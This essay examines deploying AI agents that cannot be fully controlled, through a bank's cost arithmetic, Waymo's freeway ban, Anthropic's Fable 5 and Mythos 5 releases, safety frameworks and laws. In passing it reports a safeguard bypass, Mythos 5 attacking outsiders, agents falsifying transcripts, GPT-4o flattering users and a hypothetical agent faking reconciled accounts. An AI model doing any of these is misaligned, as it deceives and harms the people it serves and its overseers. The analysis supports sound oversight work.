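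If the agent drafts letters, a colleague spends a few minutes rewriting each failure that gets through. At £5 each, ten failures cost £50 a day, and the bank should obviously use the agent. If an agent with the same model and failure rate moves money instead, and the average failure sends £2,000 to a stranger who keeps it, ten failures cost £20,000 a day, twice what the agent saves.

The daily cost is the number of tasks per day × the failure rate × the share of failures missed × the share of the harm that is irreversible × the harm per failure. The table shows this cost at different catch rates. The last column shows the cost if the bank holds each payment for a day and so recovers 95% of the money that would otherwise be lost.

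| Failures caught in time | Failures that get through each day | Cost: drafting | Cost: final payments | Cost: payments held for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | £250 | £100,000 | £5,000 |
| 90% | 10 | £50 | £20,000 | £1,000 |
| 99% | 1 | £5 | £2,000 | £100 |

Catching 99% of failures instead of 90% prevents as much harm as making the agent fail a tenth as often. If payments are final, the bank breaks even when it catches 95% of failures. If it holds payments for a day, it comes out ahead even when it catches only half of the failures, and it doesn't need to understand the model any better. The delay is a problem for customers who need same-day payment, such as those completing a house purchase.

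An average can also hide which mistakes cause most of the harm. The £20,000 might come from nine mistakes of £10 and one of £19,910. If the bank capped the agent's payments at £500 and left larger ones to its staff, that day's loss would be at most £590.

### Waymo leaves the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now deploys its cars on some kinds of road but not others. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After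 A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too, although the order didn't require it to. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after*). It kept carrying passengers on city streets.

On average, Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. But the DMV was worried about a particular failure in places where people work on foot, which had recurred even though Waymo took corrective steps after similar incidents in May.

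The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, which is different from explaining the fault. City streets also have roadworks, but cars travel more slowly there, so a car that misreads a closure has more time to stop and does less damage if it doesn't.

### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, giving different users different permissions without changing the weights. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It offered Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking, only to vetted organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. It also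 began keeping both models' traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

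The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

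On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to what the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government had approved its users. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

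Anthropic had objected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt all new releases. The objection is right, and it also counts against requiring complete control in general. It is more useful to ask how much a particular bypass adds to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic has since proposed grading bypasses by that measure, and by how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on what it adds. But if developers always compare a new model with those already on sale, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last without failing the comparison.

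The order could take effect within hours only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

Vetting users protects against people who would misuse a model, but not against a model that misbehaves on its own. At launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. But in scenarios AISI built after the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than Opus 4.8 did, and the same behaviour could have occurred with a vetted customer who had good intentions.

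### Checking the product instead of its author

Sometimes people can check an AI's output so thoroughly that they don't need to trust the AI. A formal proof is a series of small steps, each of which has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again.

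In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to write proofs of security properties for 123 existing open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years. Nobody had to understand Claude's weights to know that the proofs were valid.

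Unlike a sample of tests, a proof covers every case within its scope, though the scope may be narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs built from software libraries won't crash. The proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 MB and to a simplified model of one kind of computer.

A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof shows only that a model of the program meets a specification, the statement of what the program should do. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point is sound. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part.

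A bank could ask its agent to write a mortgage calculator and a proof that the calculator follows the agreed formula for monthly repayments. After checking the proof, the bank could use the calculator even if it distrusted the agent. It couldn't check the agent's advice this way, because nobody has a formula for whether a first-time buyer should fix her rate for two years or five. The bank should therefore give an agent it can't fully control more freedom on tasks where it can check the result.

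### What the companies' own rules test

The large developers have written frameworks that set out when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Most of the tests concern *capability*, meaning what a model could do itself or help someone do. Tests of *control* assess whether people could notice this and stop it. The companies revise their frameworks often, but the differences between the 2025 versions are informative.

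| Framework | Test of capability | Where control comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | For example, whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic | A model that could would need an "affirmative case" that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Whether a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (High) or open "unprecedented new pathways" (Critical) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and for Critical models during development too |
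| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Whether a model reaches set levels of dangerous ability, for example in cyberattacks | One test is whether the company can rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | No separate test |

Google DeepMind came closest to testing control directly, but its test began with capability, specifically whether the model understood its situation well enough and could act stealthily enough to get around basic oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI considered control mainly after a model had crossed a capability threshold. Meta's 2025 framework was about what attackers could do with a model, so it would not have held back a model for resisting correction.

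Starting with capability is reasonable because a model that can't do much harm doesn't need much control. Capability is also easier to measure than good behaviour, since a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, while a model that behaves well may only have recognised the test. But a model can stay below every capability threshold and still do harm. OpenAI's thresholds gave the company no reason to delay the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because the flattery could not have helped anyone cause a catastrophe.

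Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) divides risks in a similar way. It covers a list of "tracked high-risk capabilities". The company's general procedures for managing AI cover risks that don't threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does test control. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

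- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that assesses whether someone can afford a mortgage would count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but an agent that only waives overdraft fees probably would not.

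Under the article, overseers must interpret the system's output, not its weights. A bank could presumably use a model that nobody can fully explain and still comply, as long as its staff knew which mistakes the model tends to make and could reverse its decisions. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. But a trained employee with a stop button would have little control if she had three seconds to judge each application. European lawmakers have postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

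California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The law lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way a model could cause such an incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that they get around the company's oversight.

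SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do and to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't forbid anyone to release a model they can't control. Companies must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Mythos 5's attack on the software project probably would not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger, not Anthropic. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in came closer to qualifying, since some of them falsified their own transcripts.

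### Failing a task on purpose

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. The 37-page code is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported in September 2026 that the code ranks human control above finishing a task. If a model can't complete a task without working around the rules, it must fail the task.

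This would help the bank a good deal if models followed it. Staff will notice by the end of the day if an agent can't reconcile two accounts and leaves the task undone, but they may never notice if it edits a record to make the accounts match. In the example of 10,000 tasks, the rule could help staff catch some of the 10 failures that get through, even if the agent got just as many tasks wrong.

But a written rule does not control a model until training makes the model follow it, and Microsoft had not yet trained a model on the draft. The model would also have to recognise when its plan works around a rule. A model that justified its plans with bad arguments, as Mythos 5 did, could break Microsoft's rule while claiming to follow it. Microsoft would have to accept that its agents sometimes give up on tasks where a competitor's agent, more willing to work around rules, appears to succeed.

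### The case for deploying anyway

Some faults appear only in use, so a developer that waits for tests to find every fault will never deploy. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattering behaviour, which became obvious within days of release. Anthropic's staff, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Amazon's report still prompted the government's order three days after the launch.

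The need to learn from use is a good reason to begin with a small release, but a weaker reason for a large one. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users when it started flattering them, and OpenAI could have learned the same lesson from far fewer. A bank can start by offering its mortgage agent to 200 customers, with an employee also checking the agent's advice, and let the agent advise more people as its record improves. The bank would still have to watch for rare failures afterward.

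Delaying deployment also means giving up its benefits. If Waymo's figures are right, taking its cars off city streets would lead to more injuries, because human drivers would make some of those journeys. Anthropic relays a report from Stripe, a payments company, that Fable 5 completed a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months. These benefits are real, but Waymo and Anthropic have an obvious interest in the numbers, and the risks may fall on people who don't benefit. For example, a bank saves money when it replaces clerks with an AI agent, but its customers are harmed if the agent gives bad advice.

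Employers also have only partial control over human workers. Banks can't read their clerks' minds, and some clerks make serious mistakes or steal. Banks manage this with spending limits, second signatures and audits, and by giving new staff less authority than experienced staff. They could treat an AI agent the same way.

This is a strong argument against requiring complete control of an AI system, but people know more about clerks than about models. Employers have centuries of experience with human dishonesty, and a clerk who was careful last year is usually careful this year. A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one, as the rates in AISI's scenarios showed. A clerk also has a salary and a reputation to lose. Above all, a bank that runs 500 copies of an agent is relying on a single model rather than on 500 different clerks.

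### The case for waiting

Copies of a model can all fail together. The agent described earlier, which gets 1% of its payments wrong, might make no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, then get all 10,000 payments wrong on the other day because of an update or a confusing new form. Its failure rate would still be 1%. But staff who can catch 90 failures a day would miss 9,910 on the bad day, an average of about 99 a day instead of 10. At £2,000 each, the average cost would rise from £20,000 a day to about £198,000.

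The bank can guard against this and still let the agent make payments. It could limit the total that the agent may send in an hour, and have ordinary software stop the agent when customers' complaints jump. It could also give half the work to a model from a different developer, although two models trained on much of the same text may misread the same form. The calculation shows that a bank can't approve an agent on its average failure rate alone.

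Competition makes it harder to wait for good evidence. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast". Tests, government approval and anything else required before a release could therefore easily end up rushed. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company, which would also cover models that are dangerous even before release.

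A developer might answer that if it waits, a less careful competitor will take its customers. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If so, rules that bind every developer are better than relying on one to hold back. This argument is much less convincing from a bank. If the bank keeps its agent away from payments for six months while a rival doesn't, it may lose some business, but its customers' money is no less safe.

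The argument for waiting is strongest where nobody could undo the harm. The average daily result is a sensible guide for a bank that can absorb bad days, but a poor one when a single failure could bankrupt the bank or kill a great many people, because there may be no later days over which to average the loss. Most deployments do not carry this risk. If a bank withdraws an agent that drafts letters, for example, its staff can write them the same day.

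Waiting reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time to improve the system or the checks on it. A bank that is holding an agent back should therefore decide in advance what results would justify giving it more authority. For instance, it might let the agent make final payments once staff can catch at least 99% of planted errors and an unannounced drill has shown that they can stop the agent when things are going wrong.
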